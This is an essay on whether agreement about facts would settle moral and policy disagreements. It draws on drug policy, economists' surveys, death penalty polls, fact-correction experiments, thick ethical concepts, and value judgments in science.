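John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of individual freedom, that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. The opposing view, paternalism, permits the law to restrict people for their own benefit. Even if Nadia and her brother Karim agreed that legal heroin would kill 400 more users a year and hurt nobody else, she might favour a ban to save those users, while he might think adults are entitled to take that risk.

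Addiction complicates Karim's position. Mill himself denied that people are free to sell themselves into slavery, and many paternalists think an addict is in much the same condition. Psychologists can study how far addiction weakens self-control. Karim might accept that it does so a great deal and conclude that the law may protect people who are already addicted. He would still have to decide whether the law may also stop a competent adult who fully understands the risk from taking a first dose.

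Whether harm to users should count as much as harm to others is therefore a large part of what evidence can't settle, and the same finding can support opposite policies. Broman et al. judged that every drug except cannabis does more harm to its users than to other people, and concluded that money should go to health care rather than prisons. A paternalist could take the finding as a reason to keep drugs illegal, while Mill would have seen it as a reason to leave users alone. Even a paternalist has to show that a ban helps the people it is meant to protect, and a user who goes to prison and loses a job may be worse off than before.

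Some people think drug use is wrong whatever its effects. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1990 that nicotine and cocaine differ morally as well as medically: "Tobacco shortens one's life, cocaine debases it." We can test for such a view by imagining a drug that gives hours of blissful stupor and has no effect on health, work or family. Anyone who would still ban it has an objection that doesn't depend on overdose figures. Others would see nothing wrong with the drug and would count the bliss as a benefit.

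This disagreement also extends to Portugal's reform. The courts had treated drug users as criminals, while the dissuasion commissions treat them as people in need of help. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* objects that the country still links drug use with either crime or illness, which makes no allowance for people who take drugs without being ill and want the state to leave them alone.

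## Does agreement on the facts end moral disagreement?

Nadia would change her vote on drug policy if she learned how many deaths decriminalisation had caused, but someone who thinks drug use is wrong whatever its effects would not. Stevenson suspected that people like Nadia were common, though he had no evidence. The economist Milton Friedman was more confident. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he suggested that disinterested citizens of Western countries disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different effects from the same policy. He thought better economics could in principle remove these disagreements. He thought much less of the disagreement came from differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

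Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He argued that supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage but disagree about what a legal minimum would do. Supporters predict that it will reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman allowed that the two sides might agree about the law's economic effects and still disagree about its political or social ones. He thought the same analysis applied to tariffs, price controls, trade unions and even the choice between socialism and private enterprise.

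Friedman pointed out that his conjecture was itself a factual claim, to be judged on the evidence. The word "disinterested" makes it harder to test, because anyone who still disagrees once the predictions are settled might turn out to have an interest in the matter. *The Politics of Positivism* observes that scholars have apparently discussed this opening part of the essay less than any other. University economists are a reasonable group on which to test the conjecture, since they know the evidence and seldom stand to gain much from the policies they study.

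### Economists' facts and economists' values

In 1996 Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists in labour economics and public finance at forty leading American universities. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998) reports replies from 65 labour economists (39 per cent of those asked) and 69 public finance economists (66 per cent).

The economists rated how strongly they favoured or opposed various policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose by 10 per cent. Four other questions were about values: whether the government should redistribute more income, whether it should do so if this had no economic cost, how to weigh efficiency against equality, and how much responsibility lies with society rather than the individual. Fuchs and colleagues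 combined these four answers into a single score running from right to left.

The economists disagreed about policy almost as much as if they had marked the scale at random. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one of the thirteen proposals, a higher petrol tax. The table shows how much of the variation in support for six of the proposals could be predicted from the economists' factual estimates, their values, and both together.

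| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 3.7% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| End affirmative action | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Require individual retirement savings accounts | 8.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
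| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |

The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, supports his view least. Once Fuchs and colleagues knew an economist's values, knowing the economist's estimate of job losses did not help them predict whether he or she supported a higher minimum wage. Uniform estimates do not explain this result, since a quarter of the labour economists expected no job losses or even gains, and another quarter expected teenage employment to fall by at least 3 per cent.

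School funding fits the conjecture better. Economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, and this belief predicted their views on the policy better than their values did. Perhaps hardly anyone has a strong moral view about which level of government should pay for schools, so people are free to choose whatever works.

We should be careful about concluding that facts matter little elsewhere. A fact can matter to everyone without predicting anyone's opinion, because people with different aims draw opposite conclusions from it. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of how much drivers cut back when petrol prices rise. An economist who wants a petrol tax to raise money without changing people's behaviour will like it less if drivers cut back a lot, while one who wants it to reduce pollution will like it more. With equal numbers of each, the survey will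 show no relation between the estimate and support for the tax, although any of them might change their mind if the estimate changed.

The survey also covered only a few facts. Friedman's claim about the minimum wage concerned poverty, which depends on more than lost teenage jobs. Two economists who agree about teenage job losses may disagree about how much adults' pay would rise or which families would benefit. The estimates and values together explained only about half the variation in support for the minimum wage, and factual beliefs that the survey didn't cover may account for some of the rest.

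The answers about values may also contain beliefs about facts. Someone who thinks redistribution badly damages the economy may give equality a low score because of that damage, not because they care little about equality. When the survey stipulated that redistribution would have no economic cost, average support for it rose from 56 to 69 among the labour economists and from 53 to 71 among the public finance economists, so their first answers must have reflected some beliefs about cost. Fuchs and colleagues reply that the answers about values agreed with one another, and with opinions on policy, much more closely than opinions on different policies agreed with one another, which would be surprising if the "values" were only a summary of policy opinions. But they concede that they could not devise a test to settle this.

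The survey is therefore strong evidence against Friedman's account of the minimum wage and weaker evidence against his general conjecture. Koçak and colleagues' podcast transcripts fit the conjecture much better, because the speakers disagreed about AI mainly over causes and forecasts. The proportion of disagreement that is factual probably varies by subject.

### Support for executions without deterrence

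Polls on the death penalty show that people often hold a moral view without the factual belief usually offered for it. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults in July 2026. It found that 66 per cent favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 39 per cent thought it deterred serious crime. Among those who favoured it, half thought it deterred crime and 90 per cent thought it was morally justified. About a third of all American adults therefore support the death penalty without believing that it deters crime. Pew Research Center's *78% say there is some risk of innocent people being put to death* (2021) similarly found that 48 per cent of supporters said it does not deter crime.

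Most supporters of the death penalty also accept that the courts make mistakes. In the 2026 survey, only 32 per cent of them thought there were adequate safeguards against executing an innocent person.

Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reports that Gallup found much lower support in October 2026, with 49 per cent of adults in favour, the first reading below half since 1971. Part of the gap between the two polls comes from how they reach people. Pew interviews most people online. When it also ran telephone polls in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, a difference that would bring its 66 per cent down to between 53 and 57. Gallup also polled three months later, after Tennessee had tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, quotes campaigners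 who attribute the fall to public horror at such failures, but a drop of three points in a year, in a poll of 1,200 people, could easily be chance.

Older polls come closer to an experiment, because the public changed its mind about deterrence. Gallup (2006) found that the share of Americans who thought the death penalty lowered the murder rate fell from 62 per cent in 1985 to 34 per cent in 2006. Support for the death penalty fell only from 72 to 65 per cent over the same period. From 1986 to 1991, belief in deterrence fell by ten points while support rose by six. If most supporters had favoured the death penalty because they thought it deterred murder, support should have fallen much further. But many other things changed over those two decades, including the crime rate, so the death penalty may have lost some support because fewer people believed in deterrence and regained it for other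 reasons.

Few supporters of the death penalty give deterrence as a reason for their view. Pew Research Center (2012) reports that 13 per cent did so in 1991 and 6 per cent in 2011, while 53 per cent said in both years that murderers deserved the punishment or that it fitted the crime.

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of northern California, of whom 59 per cent favoured the death penalty and 31 per cent opposed it. People on both sides knew little about the facts and said their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence proved wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason offered for their own side. Ellsworth and Ross inferred that the attitude is not based on reasoned beliefs and may instead be an emotional expression of the kind of person someone believes they are. Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening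 of the Attitudes*, reviewed twenty years of research and similarly concluded that facts about deterrence and discrimination were generally irrelevant to people's attitudes, and that people were aware of this.

The finding is plausible, but it does not show that these people were being emotional instead of rational. Daniel and Miriam would also say, correctly, that their views did not depend on deterrence. People can't be faulted for not knowing a fact that their values make irrelevant. Endorsing every available reason is more suspicious, since few people can have examined them all. Still, a person might sincerely think several good arguments support the same conclusion.

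A high share of supporters call the death penalty "morally justified," but this is weaker evidence of their reasons than it seems, because they may simply be restating their support. Ruth would call it justified too if she became convinced that each execution prevented two murders.

### Correcting the facts

People may be wrong about what would change their minds, so it is better to change a factual belief and see whether their moral view changes too. When the Supreme Court halted executions in 1972, Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that Americans who were fully informed about the death penalty would reject it, except for those who wanted retribution. In 1976 Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about the death penalty and its effects. Support fell, but less among people who favoured retribution, as Marshall had expected. The criminologist Robert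 Bohm later taught university courses on the subject and found that students often became more opposed to executions by the end of term. When he traced them years afterwards, their opinions had largely returned to where they started.

The best-known trials of this type concern immigration. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In "The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration" (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven survey experiments, conducted over eleven years, that tested whether learning the real number makes people less opposed to immigration. In each, they gave the correct figure to some people, chosen at random. Those who received it lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that an exaggerated estimate may be a result of disliking immigration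 rather than a cause of it.

Other facts about immigration have had more effect. In a trial published in 2020, Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal gave Americans five statistics about immigrants, including how many there were and how many were unemployed or in prison. People who saw the statistics thought better of immigrants, and Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration. The changes were still present four weeks later. Also in 2020, Ingar Haaland and Roth reported that Americans became more supportive of immigration after reading research that found it did not harm local workers. They found that reading the research also affected people's willingness to sign a real petition.

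The number of immigrants is not itself a reason for or against admitting more. Someone who worries about wages needs to know how immigrants affect wages, and someone who worries about crime needs to know how many commit crimes. So it is not very surprising that correcting only people's beliefs about the total achieved so little.

Ilyana Kuziemko and her colleagues found a similar contrast in "How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?" (2015). When they showed Americans how unequal incomes had become, many more people called inequality a serious problem, but support for most taxes and benefits barely changed. The exception was the estate tax, the federal tax on large inheritances. Support for it doubled when people learned how few families pay it, presumably because many had thought it would fall on families like their own. Distrust of government partly explains why support for the other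 policies barely changed. People who distrust the government can agree that inequality is bad and still not want to give the government more money to reduce it.

These trials show that correcting a fact can change a policy view, sometimes by a lot, but that most corrections change beliefs more than attitudes. They also address a narrower question than Stevenson's. He asked whether people who agreed on *all* the relevant facts would still disagree, but no experimenter has brought about such agreement, and correcting one belief leaves every other factual disagreement in place.

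### When values come first

Friedman warned that experts and laymen are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit their values. If they do this, people who disagree about policy will also disagree about the facts when surveyed, but settling the facts will be harder than he hoped.

For "Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization" (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students. Half supported the death penalty and believed that it deterred murder, and half opposed it and believed that it did not. Every student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found deterrence and the other found the opposite. The researchers switched the results for half the students so that neither method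 always favoured the same side.

Students on both sides thought the study that supported them was better conducted and more convincing, and they readily found faults in the other. Those faults were often real. Sellin's critics and Donohue and Wolfers showed that both types of comparison have misled researchers. But the students overlooked equally serious faults when they liked the result. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they favoured it more, and opponents said they opposed it more.

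Lord and his colleagues thought it was sometimes reasonable for people to be harder on a study that contradicts their beliefs. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect a mistake. The researchers thought the students went wrong by using their existing belief to dismiss half the evidence and then treating the other half as new support for that belief.

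The finding that people distrust unwelcome studies has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence pushes their views further apart. The original experiment relied on students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, rather than measuring the change directly. When Arthur Miller and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, people again said they had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not confirm this. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three much larger experiments, on the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned people to read evidence on one side or the other. On average, people moved slightly towards the evidence they read, whichever side they had started on. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and likewise found almost no sign that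 corrections backfire.

Moral views can also change factual beliefs without any new evidence. In "What Dilemma?" (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked people about acts such as executing murderers and harshly interrogating terrorist suspects. People rated how wrong each act was regardless of its consequences, and also what consequences they expected it to have. The more wrong people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. Ruth's views fit this pattern, since she thinks executions are bad, prevent few murders and kill innocent people. She could be right on all three points, but an act that is bad in itself may still have good consequences.

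Beliefs about consequences could produce this sort of correlation by influencing moral judgments. To test whether moral judgments also influence beliefs about consequences, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its harms or benefits, yet they changed what readers believed about both. The essay against the death penalty may have reminded readers of wrongful convictions they already knew about, but their factual beliefs still depended partly on which moral argument they had just read.

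The law professor Dan Kahan thinks that group loyalty explains much of this. An ordinary person's belief about gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but that person may lose friends if the belief conflicts with their group's. Kahan argues that people therefore tend to form the factual beliefs that mark them as loyal members, and that those who are good at reasoning use their skill to defend these beliefs.

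He and three colleagues tested this in a study of 1,111 Americans, "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government". Some people saw figures from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 per cent of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. But it looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Most people got this wrong, though those who were better with numbers were more likely to get it right.

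Other people saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with changes in crime replacing changes in the rash. People now did better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points for people who were poor with numbers and 45 for those who were good with them, so skill with numbers seemed to have made people more partisan.

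That last result is doubtful. Emil Persson and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that people misread figures in favour of their politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue more generally that experiments like Kahan's usually cannot distinguish loyalty to a group from ordinary trust in what one already believes. Liberals and conservatives already believe different things about guns, and a person who checks a surprising result more carefully than an expected one is not necessarily protecting an identity.

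It is also unfair to accuse people of resisting the facts when researchers have not established them. In 2012, a National Research Council panel concluded that research had not shown whether the death penalty deters crime. The evidence therefore supports neither the half of the death penalty's supporters who believe that it deters nor the half who do not. Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, points out that another of the council's panels had reached much the same verdict in 2004 on laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

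### Why corrections fail

Suppose we tell someone that a belief they hold about a policy is false, and their attitude toward the policy stays the same. The belief may never have been decisive, the person may not have accepted the correction, or they may have found another reason for their attitude. Each explanation has different consequences for Stevenson's claim that people can agree on the facts and still disagree in attitude.

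A fact is pivotal for someone if learning it would move them across their threshold. Deterrence is not pivotal for Daniel or Miriam, and the number of immigrants seems not to have been pivotal for most of the people Hopkins and his colleagues studied. Someone who keeps their view after learning a fact that isn't pivotal for them has made no mistake, because the fact was irrelevant to that dispute in Stevenson's sense. The disagreement may still be partly about other facts. A man who keeps opposing immigration after learning the true number of immigrants may be wrong about how immigrants affect his wages, and Haaland and Roth's trial suggests that some such people would change their minds if they learned about those effects.

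If the person never believed the correction, the two sides still disagree in belief, and the trial has not tested Stevenson's claim. A good trial therefore measures beliefs as well as attitudes after the correction. But what people report in a survey isn't always what they believe. John Bullock and his colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. Some people had apparently been answering to support their party. Democrats and Republicans may therefore disagree about the facts less than polls suggest. If so, settling the facts would do less to reconcile them than the polls imply, because they already agree on some of those facts.

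Replacement, in which people swap one factual belief for another that lets them keep their position, is the hardest case to interpret. Brian Gaines and his colleagues followed a group of students through the first years of the Iraq war, which the American government had justified by claiming that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Strong Republicans largely accepted that no weapons had been found, but many of them concluded that Iraq had moved or destroyed them, and continued to support the war. Frederik Jørgensen and Mathias Osmundsen found something similar when they corrected Danes' beliefs about non-Western immigrants. People accepted the figures but interpreted them in ways that let them keep their policy views.

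If people can always find a new reason, then their attitude is supporting their beliefs and not the other way round. This doesn't threaten Stevenson's claim, but it does weaken his advice to proceed as though agreement on the facts will produce agreement in attitude. Each new reason gives the other side something else to investigate, as he wanted, but the investigation might never end, and the parties could spend years on facts that neither of them cares about.

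A person who turns to another reason may have held it all along. Daniel gave three reasons for the death penalty at the start, so if he stops believing in deterrence and says that murderers still deserve to die, he is repeating one of them. It would be different if he had said the week before that what murderers deserve is unimportant. The polls provide little evidence that death penalty supporters as a group switched from deterrence to deserved punishment. Fewer of them mentioned deterrence in 2011 than in 1991, but the share who cited deserved punishment was the same.

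A researcher who wanted to tell these explanations apart would have to question people before correcting their factual beliefs. Ruth could say how many murders an execution would need to prevent before she supported it, and how much each of her other reasons mattered. If she then accepted evidence that each execution prevented two murders, which is above her threshold of 1.2, she might vote to keep the death penalty, as she had said she would. She might instead vote against it and say that the risk of executing an innocent person now seemed far worse to her than it had the week before. In that case, either she had misjudged her own values or she was protecting her conclusion, and we might have to correct several more of her beliefs to find out which.

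## Can the facts be stated without taking a moral side?

Before anyone can find out whether Ruth's vote depends on the facts, someone has to tell her the facts in words that don't favour one side. Some philosophers doubt this is possible. They argue that nobody can split a thick term such as "cruel" into a description and an evaluation, and that scientists have to make value judgments before they have any facts to report.

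### Can we take "cruel" apart?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave thick terms their name in 1985. Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate an act without telling us much about it. A parent who hears only that a teacher did something wrong does not know whether the teacher hit a child or lost the homework. The word "cruel" would tell the parent more about the act and would also criticize the teacher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that whether a thick term applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act.

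The philosopher R. M. Hare thought we could separate the description in a word like "cruel" from the evaluation. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), Hilary Putnam reads him as dividing "cruel" into a description, "causing deep suffering", and a judgment that the act is wrong.

Putnam replies that the description does not fit cruelty. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person so that the gift goes to waste may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. We could add that the pain must be unnecessary, but then we would need to decide which purposes make pain necessary, and that is partly a moral question.

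The philosopher John McDowell had a more general argument. He thinks an outsider who cannot enter into a community's moral outlook, even in imagination, would fail to predict which new acts the community would call cruel. If "cruel" were a neutral description with an attitude attached, the outsider could learn the description alone and make those predictions without understanding why anyone minded the acts. But mocking a child's stammer, pulling the wings off a fly and hiding a prisoner's letters from home have little in common except what a person who cares about cruelty sees in them.

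This argument is persuasive, but it may not show that the description and the evaluation are inseparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephan Burton's proposal that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance of putting oneself first is bad, so an outsider who understood only the neutral part would still misapply the word, even though the two parts would be distinct.

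Hare also argued that people can use a thick term without endorsing the evaluation. He borrowed a story about a schoolboy who hits a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher says this was rude, and the boy later grins and tells his victim, "I'll grant it was rude." Hare concluded that the boy accepts the description without condemning the act. Putnam thinks the boy may mean that rudeness does count against an act, but that his classmate deserved it. That reading explains why the remark is worth making, since nobody would bother to say that an act is sometimes right if nothing counted against it, as with going to a restaurant.

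The word "lewd" is a better example for Hare's side. Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, had argued that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it follows that the act is rude, so an evaluation can follow from a purely factual premise. By the same reasoning, an overt sexual display would have to be lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But plenty of people would accept that a dance is an overt sexual display and, without contradicting themselves, see nothing bad about it, because they reject the sexual morality that usually comes with the word "lewd".

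Simon Blackburn, who like Stevenson thinks that moral judgments express attitudes, concludes that there are no thick concepts, only words that people habitually use with approval or disapproval. Pekka Väyrynen still calls such words "thick" but also denies that the evaluation is part of their meaning. On his view, someone who calls a dance lewd usually conveys disapproval in roughly the way that a guest who says "it's getting late" conveys a wish to leave, although "late" does not mean that. He argues that neutral paraphrases are so hard to find because the standard for applying these words varies with the setting. A remark must be more offensive to count as rude in a barracks than at a funeral, so no fixed description will cover every use, whether or not the word's meaning includes an evaluation.

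Väyrynen's account works well for "lewd". It is less convincing for "cruel", because hardly anyone rejects the outlook behind that word, and a person who said an act was cruel but in no way bad would puzzle most listeners. Even so, the argument from thick terms rests on a modest premise, that people understand words like these. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, doubts that this premise alone can refute the distinction between facts and values, though he rejects the distinction on other grounds.

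### An execution without the word "cruel"

Suppose Ruth calls an invented execution cruel and Daniel denies it. The staff took eighty minutes to find a vein and pierced the prisoner's arms eleven times while he begged them to stop. Their superiors had known for two weeks that the staff lacked training. We ask Ruth and Daniel to drop the word "cruel" and go through this account line by line.

They may find a disagreement in belief. Perhaps Ruth thinks the prisoner was conscious throughout, while Daniel thinks a sedative took effect after ten minutes. A doctor who examined the records might be able to tell them who is right.

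But they may agree on every line. Ruth then says it is wrong to put anyone through this, and Daniel says the prisoner suffered no more than he deserved. Their argument about "cruel" was about what the prisoner deserved, which they still disagreed about after agreeing about deterrence. Or Daniel may say the officials were cruel to ignore the warning, but that this is no objection to executions by trained staff. In that case he and Ruth disagreed only about what this execution implies for others.

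McDowell's argument does not prevent any of this. It concerns a neutral description that would fit every cruel act, including acts nobody has yet thought of. Ruth and Daniel only need to describe one execution, which they can do without defining "cruel".

Values still influence what goes into the record. Someone with no grasp of cruelty might note the temperature of the room and leave out the begging. Each line could be accurate and neutral, but knowing which lines to include requires understanding why people object to cruelty. Daniel will also want the record to say what the prisoner did to his victims. Ruth may reply that this has no bearing on how the state should treat him. Including it is still better, because leaving it out would settle their disagreement about its relevance in her favour.

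Neutral wording can also mislead. In *Fact and Value*, the philosopher John Dupré imagines a psychologist who stops calling a boy violent and reports that he scored 84 on the "Smith-Jones physical assertiveness scale". The boy's parents will find this much less alarming, even if only the most violent children score that high. They need to know whether 84 is high and whether to worry. An official could describe the execution as "a prolonged venous access procedure", which would be true but hide what most people want to know. Dupré thinks we have good reason to use evaluative language, because it guides how we respond to what it describes. Ruth and Daniel should therefore set "cruel" aside to find out where they disagree, and then go back to arguing about what, if anything, was wrong with the execution.

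### How much evidence is enough?

A statement in neutral words may still be false, so someone has to decide when there is enough evidence to assert it. In "The Scientist *qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision is partly ethical. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. For Rudner, that judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be "in the typically ethical sense" (quoted in Magnus 2018, *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*). Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

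Other institutions make the same judgment openly. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas points out that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because it is much worse to send home someone who is having one. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go free in order to avoid convicting innocent ones.

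For example, suppose Helen and Omar sit on a town council, and both think there is a probability of 0.3 that a chemical in the town's water causes cancer. Let *m* be the cost of missing a real danger and *f* the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the chemical is dangerous, a council member should vote to ban it when

*p·m* ≥ (1 − *p*)·*f*

which means that *p* must be at least *f*/(*f* + *m*). Helen thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Omar thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so his is 0.5. Helen votes for a ban now, and Omar wants to see more evidence first.

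They also need different evidence to change their votes. Omar would vote for a ban after a study whose result was at least 2.3 times as likely if the chemical is dangerous as if it is harmless. Helen would drop her support only after a result about 3.9 times as likely if the chemical is harmless as if it is dangerous. They agree exactly about how strong the evidence is, though someone who saw only their votes might think that Omar was ignoring it or that Helen was panicking.

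Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. In this example, a toxicologist would tell the council that the probability is 0.3 and leave Helen and Omar to apply their own thresholds.

Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. She could report a range instead, but Magnus observes that she would then have to decide how wide to make it. A wider range is less likely to be wrong but also less useful to the council. For example, a range from 0 to 1 can't be wrong, but it gives the council no information.

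Rudner is right that the value judgment never quite disappears, but it may become too small to affect the decision. Suppose the toxicologist cautiously reports a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Helen's threshold lies below the whole range and Omar's lies above it, so both vote as before. A toxicologist more or less worried about mistakes might have chosen a somewhat different range, but neither vote would have changed. Jeffrey's advice can therefore leave most of the decision to the people responsible for it.

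### The rat livers

Douglas argues that values enter science well before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study that regulators relied on to set limits for dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. The researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years and gave a fourth group none. They then prepared slides of the rats' livers and recorded which slides showed tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

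An expert deciding between "tumour" and "no tumour" can easily foresee the consequences. If experts overlook too many tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators will protect people too little. If they see tumours that are not there, companies will pay for needless precautions. An industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s found less cancer, and its results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. In Douglas's view, an expert who cannot tell what a slide shows has to consider which mistake would be worse.

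Suppose that ten of fifty rats clearly have tumours and that slides from another ten are doubtful. An expert who most fears missing a cancer counts all the doubtful slides and reports tumours in 40 per cent of the rats. An expert who most fears a false alarm counts none of them and reports 20 per cent. Anyone who sees only the final percentage will take it for plain data.

We can extend Jeffrey's advice to the slides. The experts could report ten clear cases and ten doubtful ones, or give each doubtful slide a 40 per cent chance of being a tumour, for a total of fourteen expected cases. Douglas gives Rudner's answer, that the 40 per cent is itself a judgment that could be mistaken. She also has a practical objection, that scientists make many such choices and often cannot say how each affects the result. For instance, people who study the causes of disease often rely on death certificates,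 which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and no one knows quite how unreliable.

Her practical answer is stronger. Nobody can report results under every combination of choices. But researchers can report results under the few choices that matter most. The disagreement about the rat livers came to light because someone had kept the slides for others to check.

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence, so an expert who detests chemical companies has no excuse for seeing cancer in a clearly healthy liver. Elliott and Richards's *An Introduction to Values and Science* points out that values also matter less as the uncertainty falls. It reports that most philosophers in the field now reject the ideal of value-free science, but that several have recently tried to revive it. Some of these defenders want to keep science trustworthy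 for people whose values differ. Their concern is reasonable, since Omar would have grounds for complaint if the toxicologist had used Helen's values to decide what to tell him.

### Measuring well-being

More evidence would not remove every value judgment from science, because researchers also have to decide what to measure. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a scientific claim "mixed" if it is about an empirical relationship but defining at least one of its terms requires a value judgment. Her main examples come from research on well-being.

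Suppose a prison introduces compulsory work. A year later, the prisoners say they are more satisfied with their lives, but they are bored or in pain for more of the day. The work has increased their well-being if well-being is satisfaction with one's life, but reduced it if well-being is how pleasant one's experiences are. Larger samples would make both measurements more precise, but we still wouldn't know which one measures well-being. The experts who ranked drugs by harm had a similar problem.

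Dupré gives the example of rape. Until fairly recently, the law in many places held that a man could not rape his wife, because it gave her no right to refuse him. Anyone who counted rapes under that definition would have left out every rape within marriage. When people came to accept that a wife has the same right to refuse as anyone else, the number of acts that counted as rape rose, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. A criminologist comparing two countries or decades has to choose a definition, and every definition depends on a view about consent.

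Economists do something similar when they call a distribution of goods "Pareto optimal", which means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The term has a precise definition, but it also sounds like praise. Dupré points out that a world in which one man owns everything would be Pareto optimal if he enjoyed owning everything, since giving even a crust of bread to a starving child would reduce his pleasure.

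Researchers can avoid making a mixed claim by saying exactly what they measured. People can accept that "compulsory work made prisoners more satisfied with their lives" whatever they think well-being is. But the prison's governor wants to know whether the prisoners are better off, and a satisfaction score cannot show that without a further judgment. Alexandrova therefore accepts mixed claims, but asks researchers to state the value judgments in their definitions and discuss them with the people the research affects, including the prisoners in this case.

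### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Even researchers who agree on the question and the data still make many choices that their politics may influence. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for this influence in an earlier experiment that Breznau had run with two colleagues. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before they started, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

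Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect and then designed its own analysis. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from a large fall in support to a large rise. On average, teams that favoured immigration found that it raised support, and teams that opposed it found that it lowered support, both very slightly. The averages differed by only 0.033 on the scale the researchers used. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and other characteristics, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. That is roughly the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

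They traced about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five choices about method. A team could, for example, count all the immigrants living in a country or only the net number arriving each year, and it could analyse each social programme separately or combine them into one score. Only teams that opposed immigration used the combinations that produced the most negative results, and only teams that favoured it used those that produced the most positive ones. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated the methods of politically moderate teams higher than those of either other group. Strong opinions may have led to worse methods, or reviewers may prefer conventional ones.

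Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias and that only nine teams opposed immigration. They call their evidence exploratory.

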